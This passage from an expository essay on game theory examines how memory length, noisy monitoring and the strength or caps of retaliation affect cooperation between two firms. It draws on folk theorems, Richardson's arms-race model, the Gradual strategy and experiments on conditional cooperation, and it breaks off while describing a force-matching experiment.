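The argument carries over to games with two players and a fixed target outcome. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) uses a strategy in which both players hold each other to their floors for L rounds after any deviation and then return to the target. In the donation game this is the all-or-none rule. In general, a patient player's largest possible gain from one deviation must be less than L times that player's loss in each round of punishment. In the donation game the gain is c and the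 loss is b − c, which gives the earlier condition.

Turn-taking is harder to support. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, give an example that applies to the two firms. Suppose the firms lend in alternate months and threaten to refuse for ever if any of the last M months departs from the pattern. Suppose also that only the oldest month in the record is wrong. It takes several deviations to produce such a record, but a subgame perfect equilibrium has to hold after any record. Under the rule, both firms should refuse. But if the firm whose turn it is lends anyway, the wrong month drops out of the record next month, all M remembered months fit the pattern, and the alternation resumes. For a patient firm this is well worth c. If the rule is relaxed to allow it, the firm has the same reason to lend when the wrong month is one month more recent, then two,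 and so on until no record triggers punishment.

The all-or-none rule avoids this problem. If one firm deviates from mutual lending or mutual refusal, the result is always a mixed month, with one firm lending and another refusing, which nobody could mistake for normal play or for punishment. Under turn-taking, a mixed month is normal play, so a firm can imitate normal play on its own during a punishment.

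There are two known remedies.

- Mailath and Olszewski set aside fixed dates as announcement periods. In one month out of every T, both firms lend if the pattern has held since the last such month. If they don't both lend, they refuse from then on. Neither firm can restart the pattern alone. But the firms must know the date, even though they need not remember the history.
- Barlo and colleagues do without a calendar. They build recognisable sequences of moves into normal play and into each punishment, so that a firm can tell from the recent past which one is under way. They compare these sequences to rituals.

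With such devices, sufficiently patient players with finite memory can approximate any outcome in which each gets more than their floor (defined for opponents who don't randomise). Sabourian (1998), in *Repeated games with M-period bounded memory (pure strategies)*, characterised the equilibria for players who don't discount, assuming that the intended paths differ enough for deviations to stand out. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) showed in *Repeated games with one-memory* that even one round of memory can be enough if the available actions are fine-grained, because players can record what happened before by varying their actions very slightly. For example, a firm could lend nine days and 23 hours to indicate that it was still punishing.

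These theorems establish what is possible but give little indication of what short-memory agents would plausibly do. Two firms seem unlikely to invent a ritual sequence of refusals that each has the right incentives to perform. Finite memory can also limit which equilibria are possible when observation is imperfect. Barlo and colleagues cite a result by Cole and Kocherlakota for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals. For some parameters, among equilibria in which both players always act alike, permanent defection is the only one possible with finite memory, while unlimited memory allows others.

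### When forgetting helps

In one setting, short memory leads players to the best outcome. Suppose the two firms each choose a file format every month. Each gets 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. Both prefer the new format, but using the old one forever is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by switching alone.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, study games like this, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other. They assume each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton, following a fixed rule that depends only on its partner's last few moves. Each player must give some probability to every rule that always plays the same action. If the chance of an automaton is small enough, and the game is long enough or the players are patient enough, equilibria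 without randomisation exist and all of them give payoffs close to the best pair.

To see why, suppose the firms were stuck with the old format. A could switch to the new one and keep using it. B would conclude that A was an automaton and would try different moves to learn which automaton it was. B would lose little by experimenting because the automaton has a short memory. B would discover that A always uses the new format and would switch too. A would therefore gain by switching first, so staying with the old format cannot have been an equilibrium.

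If automata can punish permanently, B may avoid experimenting. Aumann and Sorin construct a game in which both players could get 3 but stay at 2, because each fears that the other may be an automaton that permanently punishes one particular move. The same problem arises if an automaton can also remember its own moves, because one round of memory is then enough for grim trigger. The automaton cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and defects otherwise, so its first defection leads it to defect in every later round.

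The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because no pair of payoffs in that game is best for both players. In the donation game, each firm would most like to receive help without giving it. Aumann and Sorin describe an older calculation for the prisoner's dilemma by Aumann, Mordecai Kurz and Jonathan Cave. If players can respond only to the partner's last move, each has eight deterministic rules, one for every combination of a first move and two responses. When rules that never do better than another rule and sometimes do worse are repeatedly removed, only tit for tat remains. This result is suggestive, but it depends on excluding all longer memories from the start.

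### When the firms see different things

So far both firms have agreed on who lent and when. In practice, B may send a good team that has a bad week, and A may conclude that B sent a poor one, based on observations that only A knows.

If such disagreements are rare, a short window helps. Suppose both firms follow the all-or-none rule with k = 2, and A wrongly believes that B refused in month 1. A refuses in month 2 while B lends. Both firms see that month 2 was mixed, so both refuse in months 3 and 4, and both lend in month 5. By then the misunderstanding has dropped out of A's window, so the two records agree again.

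Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, study this case generally, assuming that the players nearly always see the same signal. If behaviour depends only on the last L signals, each player can predict the other's next move with near certainty. Mailath and Morris show that essentially no other kind of behaviour can keep the players coordinated. With unlimited memory, a signal that only one player saw long ago may still determine what that player does.

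Coordination is much harder if the two firms' errors are unrelated. Suppose the rule requires B to lend every month, and A sees what looks like a refusal. If A trusts B to follow the rule, an error is the most likely explanation, and punishing B would only start a quarrel. But if A ignores every bad signal, B can refuse whenever it likes.

One solution makes each player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so their beliefs about each other don't matter. The economist Yuval Heller credits Piccione, as well as Ely and Välimäki, with folk theorems of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. The borderline version of generous tit for tat works on a similar principle. This solution is fragile because the players' indifference depends on the exact payoffs and error rates.

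Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Plausible Cooperation*, object that nobody could work out such finely adjusted rules, let alone learn them. In their alternative, a player is either Normal or Upset. A bad signal makes a Normal player Upset. In each round, a public event, such as a holiday, returns both players to Normal with probability q. Players choose only how to act in each state, not what upsets them. The candidate rule is to cooperate when Normal and defect when Upset.

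Compte and Postlewaite write the cost of cooperating as L, measured against a gain of 1 from mutual cooperation. For the donation game, L is therefore c/(b − c). When signals are almost always right and players are very patient, the rule is an equilibrium if q is not too large and

1 − q ≤ c/(b − c) ≤ 1/q − 1.

The upper limit is the deterrence condition in another form, since one defection leads to 1/q − 1 rounds of punishment on average. The lower limit is new and comes from the need to make punishing worthwhile. After a bad signal, a player who keeps cooperating avoids a needless breakdown if the signal was wrong, but cooperates at a loss if the partner is already Upset. If that loss is small, the player would rather ignore every bad signal.

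At q = 0.3, the firms can sustain this rule only if c/(b − c) is between 0.7 and 2.33. With c = 1, a benefit of 1.5 gives a ratio of 2, which is inside the range, but a benefit of 3 gives 0.5, which is below it. Firms with the larger benefit can't sustain the rule because neither would carry out the punishment.

Unlike the indifference solution, this equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs or accuracy. But it requires restricting what players may do. For instance, they can't wait for a second bad signal unless their mental states allow it. Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that giving players more options shrinks the range of conditions under which any particular rule is stable. They also don't explain which mental states people would have, beyond suggesting that upbringing and evolution shape them. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium.

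Cooperation depends heavily on how Upset players return to Normal. If a good signal returns them to Normal, the candidate rule becomes tit for tat, and cooperation is possible only at one exact level of signal accuracy. With accurate signals, two such players spend as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation, and either could do better by always cooperating. Cooperation also fails with accurate signals if each player returns to Normal at independent random times. Compte and Postlewaite give two ways to sustain cooperation without a public event. Players can react to bad signals only some of the time and occasionally forget that they were upset. Or one player can resume cooperating after a cooling-off period, while the other waits for a good signal.

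## Response strength when cooperation is a matter of degree

So far punishments have differed mainly in length, because the firms could only lend or refuse. When they lend by the day, punishments can also differ in size, so a firm can answer a small lapse with a small cut. The response has to be strong enough to deter lapses, but not so strong that it keeps a quarrel going.

### How a shortfall spreads

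Full cooperation is again ten days a month, and a firm's shortfall is how far it falls below that. Each firm looks at the partner's last k months and sets its own next shortfall by the same rule:

next shortfall = r × average of the partner's last k shortfalls.

With k = 1 and r = 1, this is tit for tat by the day.

After a long run of full cooperation, B sends six days by mistake, a shortfall of four. The lapse stays in A's window for k months and lowers A's help by 4r/k days in each of them, or 4r days in total. B answers those cuts by withholding another 4r² days, A answers B's cuts, and so on. Including the original four days, the firms lose

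4(1 + r + r² + …) = 4/(1 − r) days.

This total does not depend on the window length k. If r is below 1, each wave of cuts is smaller than the last, and shortfalls die out. At r = 1, the waves never shrink. Above 1, they grow until a retaliating firm sends nobody, unless a cap stops them sooner. If the firms respond with different strengths, shortfalls die out only when the product of the two strengths is below 1. Shortfalls still die out between a firm that overreacts at 1.2 and one that responds at 0.8, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

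The window does change the timing. A's response to any shortfall is spread evenly over the next k months, so it comes (k + 1)/2 months later on average. The nth wave therefore comes about n(k + 1)/2 months after the lapse. Weighting each wave by its size gives the average delay of all the lost days, counting the lapse itself as month 0:

(k + 1)r / (2(1 − r)).

Help never returns to exactly ten days in this model, so defining a recovery time requires choosing how close to ten days counts as recovered. When r is near 1, the formula also applies later in the recovery. After the uneven first months, it gives roughly the time the firms' combined shortfall takes to shrink by a further 63%.

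At r = 0.8, the average delay is 4 months for k = 1 and 12 months for k = 5. The table shows the combined shortfall in days.

| Months after the lapse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 4 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| k = 5 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Each row adds up to 20 days if continued indefinitely. With the longer window, the first reaction is much milder, but the shortfall then rises for several months as the firms' cuts accumulate in each other's windows. The shortfall takes 16 months to fall below a tenth of the original lapse, compared with 11 for k = 1, and 48 months to fall below a hundredth, compared with 21.

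At r = 1, the firms never recover. Every wave totals four days, and a new one follows every (k + 1)/2 months on average, so each firm is 4/(k + 1) days short per month. A lapse of size 1 leaves each firm permanently short by 1/(k + 1) per month. With k = 3, both firms settle at nine days. With k = 1, the firms alternate, one sending six days while the other sends ten, so each averages eight.

### How weak a response can be

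Recovery requires r to be below 1, and deterrence requires it to be at least c/b, where c and b are now the cost and benefit of one day of help. A saves c by withholding a day of help but loses rb when B withholds r days in response. A firm that doesn't discount the future therefore gains nothing by withholding help if rb ≥ c. This lower limit on r is another form of the limit for counting rules.

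When b = 3 and c = 1, any r from 1/3 up to but not including 1 deters defection and allows cooperation to recover. Discounting raises the lower limit, as it does for counting rules. At δ = 0.9, the lower limit is 0.37 for k = 1 and 0.45 for k = 5.

A firm that follows the linear rule also controls how the two firms' payoffs vary together. Over a long period, A's average shortfall is r times B's, whatever B does. With r = 0.8 and the same payoffs, each day that B withholds lowers A's payoff by 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and B's by 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. McAvoy and Hauert (2015) show more generally that one player in a donation game can force a linear relationship between the two payoffs, even when the opponent can choose any level in a continuous range.

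### Which strengths evolve

Evolution may not keep r between these limits, because weak responders can spread while everyone cooperates, as unconditional cooperators do among generous tit-for-tat players.

In *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wahl and Nowak (1999) studied rules that set a player's next level of cooperation to r times the partner's last level plus a constant, and allowed for errors. The cooperative rules that could resist defectors were optimistic (opening with a high offer), generous (always offering more than the partner had just offered) and uncompromising (offering full cooperation only if the partner did). On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule of this form can be both generous and uncompromising only if r is below 1 and the constant is 1 − r, which is the linear model above with k = 1.

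Cooperation could emerge only if b(1 − p) > c, where p is the error rate. The limit on errors is looser when help is more valuable. With c = 1, the error rate must be below two thirds at b = 3 and below one third at b = 1.5. Even when this condition held, cooperation did not seem to be evolutionarily stable. More cooperative rules generally displaced the rules that resisted defectors, and then lost to defectors themselves. The result was either an endless cycle or a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar weakness in a model with fewer strategies, where a generous rule earns the maximum payoff against its own type but uncooperative rules can always invade.

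In a 2002 model by Killingback and Doebeli, players respond to their own net payoff in the last round, not to how much their partner invested. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, review both lines of work and conclude that cooperation can evolve and persist with payoff-based rules, but that rules based only on the partner's last investment seem unable to maintain it. They compare this with the success of win-stay lose-shift among all-or-nothing rules.

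The payoff-based result has an exact threshold. Let a player raise its next investment by β for each unit of payoff, and let B′ and C′ be the benefit and cost per unit of the first small investment. Some cooperation should evolve from nothing if

β > C′ / (B′² − C′²).

When C′ = 1, β must exceed 1/8 if B′ = 3 and 0.8 if B′ = 1.5. A small investment benefits the investor here because it raises the partner's payoff, which raises the partner's next investment.

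### The case for perfect reciprocity

André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, argue that evolution should lead to r = 1. In their main model, players respond only to how much their partner gave last, and they interact long enough for giving to settle at steady levels, so earlier payoffs can be ignored. The model also assumes diminishing returns. In their simulations, giving u costs u² and is worth 2u to the partner, so the pair does best when both give u = 1.

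Suppose everyone settles at the same level u. A newcomer who gives slightly more loses 2u per extra unit given and gets back r units, worth 2r. Giving more therefore raises the newcomer's payoff if r is greater than u, and giving less raises it if r is smaller. The population is stable against a very rare newcomer only at u = r. At r = 0 nobody gives anything, at r = 0.5 everyone gives 0.5 and earns 0.75, and at r = 1 everyone gives 1 and earns 1. Earlier studies had not found a single stable rule because a range of outcomes passes this test.

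André and Day then consider what happens when newcomers meet each other. In one example, the population has r = 0.5, and the newcomers respond at 0.9 and settle at 0.51 against residents. Against a resident, a newcomer earns 0.7499, only 0.0001 less than a resident would. Two newcomers raise each other to 0.555 and earn about 0.802 each, whereas a resident who meets a newcomer earns about 0.765. Even if newcomers are 1% of the population, this advantage of 0.037 outweighs their small disadvantage in the other 99% of meetings.

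Perfect reciprocity prevents this kind of invasion. A resident with r = 1 matches the newcomer's level, so it earns as much from meeting a newcomer as another newcomer would. The simplest such rule opens at the best level and then copies the partner. Both players end up at the same level with the same payoff, whatever rule the partner uses. When both players use this rule, they get the best payoff available. It therefore beats any rule that settles at a different level, however common that rule is.

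This argument also counts against payoff-based rules. To match a partner one for one, a payoff-based player would need a β of 1/(b − c), where b and c are now the benefit and cost of one more unit of cooperation at the level where the players settle. At the best level, b equals c, so no finite β is large enough. This result is compatible with Killingback and Doebeli's because cooperation can persist in a changing mixture of rules even if no single rule is safe from invasion.

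The disagreement with Wahl and Nowak is harder to settle. André and Day attribute it to how the simulations generate new rules. If r and the constant are drawn at random, r is almost never exactly 1. Near 1, the outcome is also extremely sensitive to the constant, since two players with the same rule settle at the constant divided by 1 − r. With r = 0.99, a constant of 0.005 leads to a level of 0.5 and a constant of 0.01 leads to 1. Most rules with r near 1 therefore settle at a poor level. In their own simple simulations, André and Day deliberately set 1% of new rules to perfect reciprocity. They argue that copying is biologically simple and so should arise more often than most rules. This biological assumption is plausible, but the simulations can't test it.

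Errors are the more serious problem. André and Day acknowledge that nothing returns two perfect reciprocators to the best level after a mistake. One error of size ε permanently shifts their average level by ε/2, which is the 1/(k + 1) result for k = 1. Random errors partly cancel, so the drift grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With one error per round, the average has typically moved by about five times the size of a single error after 100 rounds.

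One suggested way to slow the drift is inertia, where a player starts from its own last level and moves only a fraction γ of the way towards the partner's. If players know what they themselves meant to do, an error then shifts the average by γε/2. At γ = 0.2 the shift is a tenth of the error, the same as with a nine-round window at r = 1. The player's own last level acts as a fading record of the partner's past levels, so the player also reacts more slowly to a real defector. Inertia only slows the drift. Stopping it requires a rule that gives more than the partner did when the partner's level is low, which a determined defector can exploit.

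For the two firms, r slightly below 1 looks safer than r = 1, because they make mistakes and because André and Day's argument against weaker responses is less compelling when returns are constant and help has a fixed maximum. No firm can invade by giving a little more than ten days, and none gains by giving less while r is above c/b. But r itself could still fall, because firms with weaker responses do just as well while everyone sends ten days and may do better after a mistake. Cooperation could therefore collapse in the way Wahl and Nowak describe.

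### How strongly people respond

People also tend to respond less than one for one, but in group experiments this makes cooperation decline. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) studied 140 students in Zurich who played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. A contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, so it cost the contributor 0.6 and created 1.6 for the group. Each player earned 32 if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

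In one part of the experiment, the players stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. For one randomly chosen member, the computer used these answers to set the contribution based on what the others actually contributed, so the players had a reason to answer truthfully. In another part, they made ten ordinary contributions, with groups reshuffled at random after each round. They also guessed what the others would contribute. Half the sessions ran the two parts in the opposite order.

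Based on their schedules, 55% of the players were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Another 12% gave more as others' contributions rose to a certain point, then gave less as those contributions rose further. The remaining 10% fitted no type. Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications of the schedule method in *Conditional cooperation*, and also found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern and free riding was frequent.

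Over the ten rounds, contributions fell in all six sessions, and average contributions were almost always below what players expected from others. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that, on average, people only partly match what others contribute. Free riders speed up the decline, but it can happen without them.

Suppose everyone gives 80% of what they expect from the others, and expects the others to give what they gave last time. Contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 8, then 6.4, and reach 1.3 in the tenth round. In the experiment, expectations moved only part of the way towards the latest contributions, much like the fading record described earlier. If they moved halfway, contributions in this example would fall by 10% a round and reach 3.9 in the tenth.

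With r = 0.8, the firms' linear rule leads back to full cooperation, while the token players' rule leads towards zero, because the two rules use different baselines. The firms measure how far the partner fell below ten days and pass on only part of that shortfall, so it shrinks over time. The token players match only part of what others gave, so contributions shrink towards zero. In both cases the long-run level is the constant in the rule divided by 1 − r. The constant is 2 days for the firms, which gives 10 days, and zero for the token players.

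The estimates of people's response strength are limited because they come from reshuffled, anonymous groups. Unlike lasting partners, these players had little reason to reward or punish anyone for the sake of later rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter also found that the schedules understate conditional cooperation, since contributions in the ten rounds depended more on expectations than the schedules predicted.

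### Unequal responses to good and bad behaviour

Using a single r means assuming that people respond equally to better and worse behaviour. If they respond more strongly to worse behaviour, a lapse can do more lasting damage. Suppose each firm starts from its own last level and moves halfway towards the partner's. If B drops from ten days to six, both firms settle at eight. But if they move all the way down to a lower partner and only halfway up to a higher one, both end up at six.

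In Chakraborty's *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, students at the University of British Columbia played a series of five-round games, each with a new partner. In some sessions the payoffs shrank to a quarter of their size after every round, so the last round was worth 1/256 of the first and players had little to gain by keeping a partner cooperative. In rounds 4 and 5 of these games, players matched defection more reliably than cooperation. They defected 88% of the time after a partner's defection (524 of 598 cases) and cooperated 61% of the time after a partner's cooperation (103 of 170).

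Much of this gap may come from people who mostly defect whatever their partner does, since they match most defections without responding to them. Chakraborty could calculate how often 47 players in these sessions cooperated after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection, and 15 of them cooperated at most 20% of the time in both cases. The gap disappears among players who had cooperated in the first round of a game. They cooperated after 158 of 193 cooperative moves (82%) and defected after 181 of 219 defections (83%).

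The gap remained when payoffs shrank by only a quarter each round. In these sessions, players who had cooperated in the first round matched 70% of cooperative moves and 90% of defections. Players became less likely to return cooperation in the later rounds, so some of the first-round cooperators may have cooperated early to keep their partner cooperating and stopped as the end approached.

The average also hides large differences in how strongly players responded. In the sessions with rapidly shrinking payoffs, a partner's cooperation raised the chance of cooperating in the last two rounds by about 48 percentage points on average, but 16 of the 47 players responded more strongly, cooperating at least 80% of the time after cooperation and at most 20% after defection. Most of the others barely responded or fitted no clear type.

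## Caps on response, and escalation

If strong responses can turn one lapse into a lasting conflict, limiting the response is an obvious safeguard. But people use "bounded response" for three different limits. Suppose firm B lets firm A down.

- **A limit on size.** A never cuts its help by more than the cap, m, which might be three days a month.
- **A limit on duration.** A withdraws all its help for two months and then starts again, as under the all-or-none rule with k = 2.
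- **A response weaker than the provocation.** A cuts its help by only half of B's shortfall (r = 0.5).

A firm can adopt any of these without the others. With a cap of three days, A could still answer a half-day shortfall with a full day's cut (r = 2). A large enough shortfall would still produce a large cut if r were 0.5 and there were no cap. Under the linear rule, quarrels die out when responses are weaker than the provocation. It is less obvious whether a cap can end quarrels between firms that overreact.

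### What a cap does to a feud

Suppose the firms usually send each other six days of help a month out of a possible ten, so that help can rise as well as fall. A dispute affects both equally, and z is the number of days by which each is above or below six. Each firm looks back one month and follows the rule

z(next) = m · tanh(r·z/m).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is an S-shaped function that is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 and −1. A small deviation is therefore followed by one about r times as large, and no deviation is followed by one of more than m days.

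Help stays at the same level from month to month when z = m · tanh(r·z/m). With u = z/m, this becomes u = tanh(ru). One solution is u = 0, which corresponds to the usual six days. Whether there are others depends only on r.

For positive u, tanh(ru) is less than ru. If r is at most 1, ru is at most u, so each deviation is smaller than the one before. The firms return to six days, which is the only resting point.

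If r is above 1, the curve tanh(ru) starts out steeper than the line u, so small deviations grow. But the curve flattens steadily and never reaches 1, so it crosses the line exactly once at a positive u. Positive deviations below this value grow and those above it shrink, so it is a stable level. By symmetry, the corresponding negative value is also stable. The usual level, between the two, is unstable. Mathematicians call this change at r = 1 a pitchfork bifurcation because a graph of the resting levels against r looks like a fork.

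For r = 2, the crossing is at u ≈ 0.96, so the stable levels are about ±0.96m. The table shows how many days below six each firm is when m = 3.

| Months after the dispute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, small dispute | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| r = 0.8, large dispute | 6.00 | 2.77 | 1.88 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| r = 2, small dispute | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.70 | 2.44 | 2.78 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
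| r = 2, large dispute | 6.00 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |

At r = 2 the firms end up 2.87 days below their usual level, whether the dispute began with a shortfall of half a day or of all six days. If both had sent half a day extra, they would have settled 2.87 days above it. The cap limits the depth of the feud, and doubling m would double that depth, but the strength of the response determines whether a feud develops.

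Just above r = 1, the depth is very sensitive to r. The stable levels are at ±0.37m for r = 1.05, ±0.66m for r = 1.2 and ±0.86m for r = 1.5. At exactly r = 1 the firms recover, unlike under the uncapped rule, but so slowly that 100 months after the large dispute they would still be more than a third of a day short.

A low cap also weakens deterrence. If A withholds all six days for a month, it saves 6c. B's response reduces A's payoff by at most mb, so the cap m must be at least 6c/b days to offset the saving. That is two days at b = 3 and c = 1, and four days at b = 1.5. If B's cap is lower, A gains by refusing completely, even though it may not gain from a small lapse.

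In *Dynamics of Two-Actor Cooperation-Competition Conflict Models*, Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008) found the same threshold in a continuous-time model of conflict between two people, groups or nations. Each actor's emotional state drifts back towards neutral and also responds to the other's state through a tanh function. Feedback strength divided by drift rate corresponds to r. With a drift rate of 0.9 and feedback of 0.5, both actors returned to neutral. With feedback of 3, both ended up positive or both negative, depending on where they started. Liebovitch and colleagues chose a function with a plateau partly to stop the states from growing without limit, so their model shows the effects of a cap but isn't evidence that people have one. In *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, Pruitt and Nowak (2014) also use S-shaped reactions to explain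 why a conflict can be stable at either a lower or a higher level of escalation.

### When a capped response becomes a switch

In the rule above, the cap and the deviation are in the same units, so the firms could count hours instead of days without changing their behavior. The scale of the actions matters a great deal in models that use the simpler form tanh(κx), where x is the raw deviation and κ is a fixed number.

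With κ = 1, if the firms count in days, a deviation of half a day produces 46% of the maximum response and a deviation of three days produces 99.5%. If they count in hours, with eight to a working day, half a day becomes x = 4 and produces 99.9%, and even two hours produces 96%. The response is then almost two-valued, with nearly the full reward for a little extra help and nearly the full punishment for a small shortfall. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) uses this form for actions that run from zero to a player's whole endowment, so κ must fall as endowments grow if responses are to stay proportional.

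A switch-like response can sometimes support cooperation. In *Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, Park, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2021) modelled players whose leaning towards cooperation depends on payoffs and on a saturating response to the partner's leaning. If the response is steep enough, a player in effect treats the partner as either cooperating or defecting. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma if twice the weight on the partner's leaning exceeds the gain from defecting, which is c in the donation game. For any given weight, cooperation is not an equilibrium if the response is too gradual.

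Payoffs also remove the symmetry of the capped rule. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Park and colleagues plotted, mutual defection was always stable, but mutual cooperation was stable only when players gave enough weight to each other.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model has no cap. If x and y are the arms of two countries, they change at the rates

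dx/dt = p₁y − f₁x + g₁

dy/dt = p₂x − f₂y + g₂.

Each country builds up arms in reaction to the other's (p), slows down as its own arms become a burden (f), and has a constant grievance (g). If y stayed fixed, x would settle at (p₁/f₁)y + g₁/f₁, so p₁/f₁ is the first country's response strength. The arms race settles down if the product of the two strengths is below 1, or

f₁f₂ > p₁p₂.

This is the same condition as for two firms with an uncapped linear rule. It does not depend on the countries' grievances, though grievances do affect the level at which they settle. Suppose both countries have f = 1 and g = 1. At p = 0.8 both settle at an arms level of 5, and at p = 0.9 they settle at 10. At p = 1.1 they cannot settle at any level, and their arms eventually grow by about 10% per unit of time.

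Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three countries can be unstable even though every pair would be stable. With f = 1 and p = 0.6, each country's strength is 0.6 towards a single rival but 1.2 towards two rivals that arm together.

Richardson said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He tested the model on the military spending of the two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew roughly exponentially. This is weak support, because spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third party. According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of this type in later spending data. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear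 powers.

Slow reactions can make even a stable arms race unstable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that each country acts on both sides' arms as they were some time τ ago. They derive the exact delay at which stability is lost, which is a third of the value in an earlier analysis by Hill. For two identical countries their formula reduces to

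τ < π / (2(f + p)).

With f = 1 and p = 0.8, and rates measured per year, the limit on the delay is about ten and a half months. Beyond that, arms levels swing up and down instead of settling. Under the firms' linear rule, a longer window slowed recovery but didn't prevent it. These countries, however, also base their own restraint on old figures, so they keep cutting after they should have stopped.

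Faria and Martynyuk also cap hostility, arguing that even hatred fuelled by propaganda has a limit. But they cap only the grievance terms, not each side's reaction to the other's arms, so arms still grow without limit if p₁p₂ exceeds f₁f₂.

### Gradual

The players in Richardson's model respond to the present level of threat, regardless of how often the other side has offended before. A player can instead punish each new offence more severely than the last. Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu proposed a strategy of this kind, called Gradual, in *Our Meeting With Gradual* (1996). A Gradual player cooperates until the partner defects. It answers the kth offence with k defections, then cooperates twice as a peace offer. The player has to count offences from the start of the game, so Gradual is not a memory-n rule for any n.

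In a round-robin of twelve strategies, with matches of 1,000 moves and the same scoring as Axelrod's tournaments, Gradual came first with 33,416 points and tit for tat came second with 31,411. Gradual gained 1,593 points of this 2,005-point lead against three opponents that ignored their partner's moves, one playing at random and two repeating a fixed cycle. Because its punishments grew, Gradual was soon defecting against them most of the time, which is the best reply to such opponents.

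Another 496 points came from a single match against Mistrust, a strategy that defects on the first move and then plays tit for tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | D | C |
| Mistrust | D | C | D | C | D |
| Gradual | C | D | C | C | C |
| Mistrust | D | C | D | C | C |

Tit for tat and Mistrust take turns defecting for the whole match. Mistrust's retaliation in round 3 comes during Gradual's peace offer, so Gradual does not punish it, and the two cooperate from round 4. Gradual also lost 84 points by making these offers to the unconditional defector.

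The peace offer would also end a quarrel between two Gradual players, since each one's retaliation runs only a round behind the other's. But the punishments never get shorter. After twenty accidental defections, spaced far enough apart for each quarrel to end, each player would have spent 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds retaliating. The tournament doesn't test this, because its players never made mistakes. Gradual therefore seems better suited to persistent offenders than to well-meaning partners who sometimes defect by mistake. A harsher variant of Gradual, which answered the nth offence with n(n + 1)/2 defections, won another contest, which Beaufils and colleagues ran with *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*. Players in that contest could also leave a match permanently.

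### Raising the stakes

Escalation can also be cooperative. Roberts and Sherratt (1998), in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, proposed a strategy called raise-the-stakes. A player starts with a small investment and increases it a little each time the partner matches or exceeds it. In their simulations, cooperation emerged this way even though some players used cheating strategies.

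The small opening offer limits what a player can lose to a stranger. Suppose firm A begins with one day of help and adds a day each month that B matches it, up to ten. If B never helps, A loses one day instead of ten. But if B follows the same rule, each firm gives only 55 days of help over the first ten months instead of 100. At b = 3 and c = 1, each forgoes a net benefit of 90, while the slow start saves A only 9 if B is a defector. More than ten strangers in eleven must therefore be defectors for the slow start to do better than opening with ten days and then copying the partner. With larger monthly increases, two cooperating firms would lose less by starting small.

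People seem to build up cooperation gradually. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each donation. Donations rose over successive rounds, whether the partner was free to choose or was a stooge who always returned the same amount. Participants also closely matched changes in what their partners gave, so they combined raise-the-stakes with proportional reciprocity. It is less clear whether animals do the same. *Development of new food-sharing relationships among nonkin vampire bats* (2019) treats it as an open question whether the strategy applies outside short economic games with human strangers.

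The main theoretical objection to raise-the-stakes is that it may not last. Killingback and Doebeli argued in 1999 that it evolves into defection once small changes to it are possible, which agrees with Doebeli and Hauert's later conclusion about rules that respond only to the partner's last investment. So raise-the-stakes may describe how two willing partners begin cooperating, but it doesn't explain why a population would keep using it.

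### Misjudging one's own force

Two people can escalate even when both are trying to return exactly what they received. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested this with six pairs of participants. Each person rested their left index finger in a support, under a lever that measured force. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. Each was told to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

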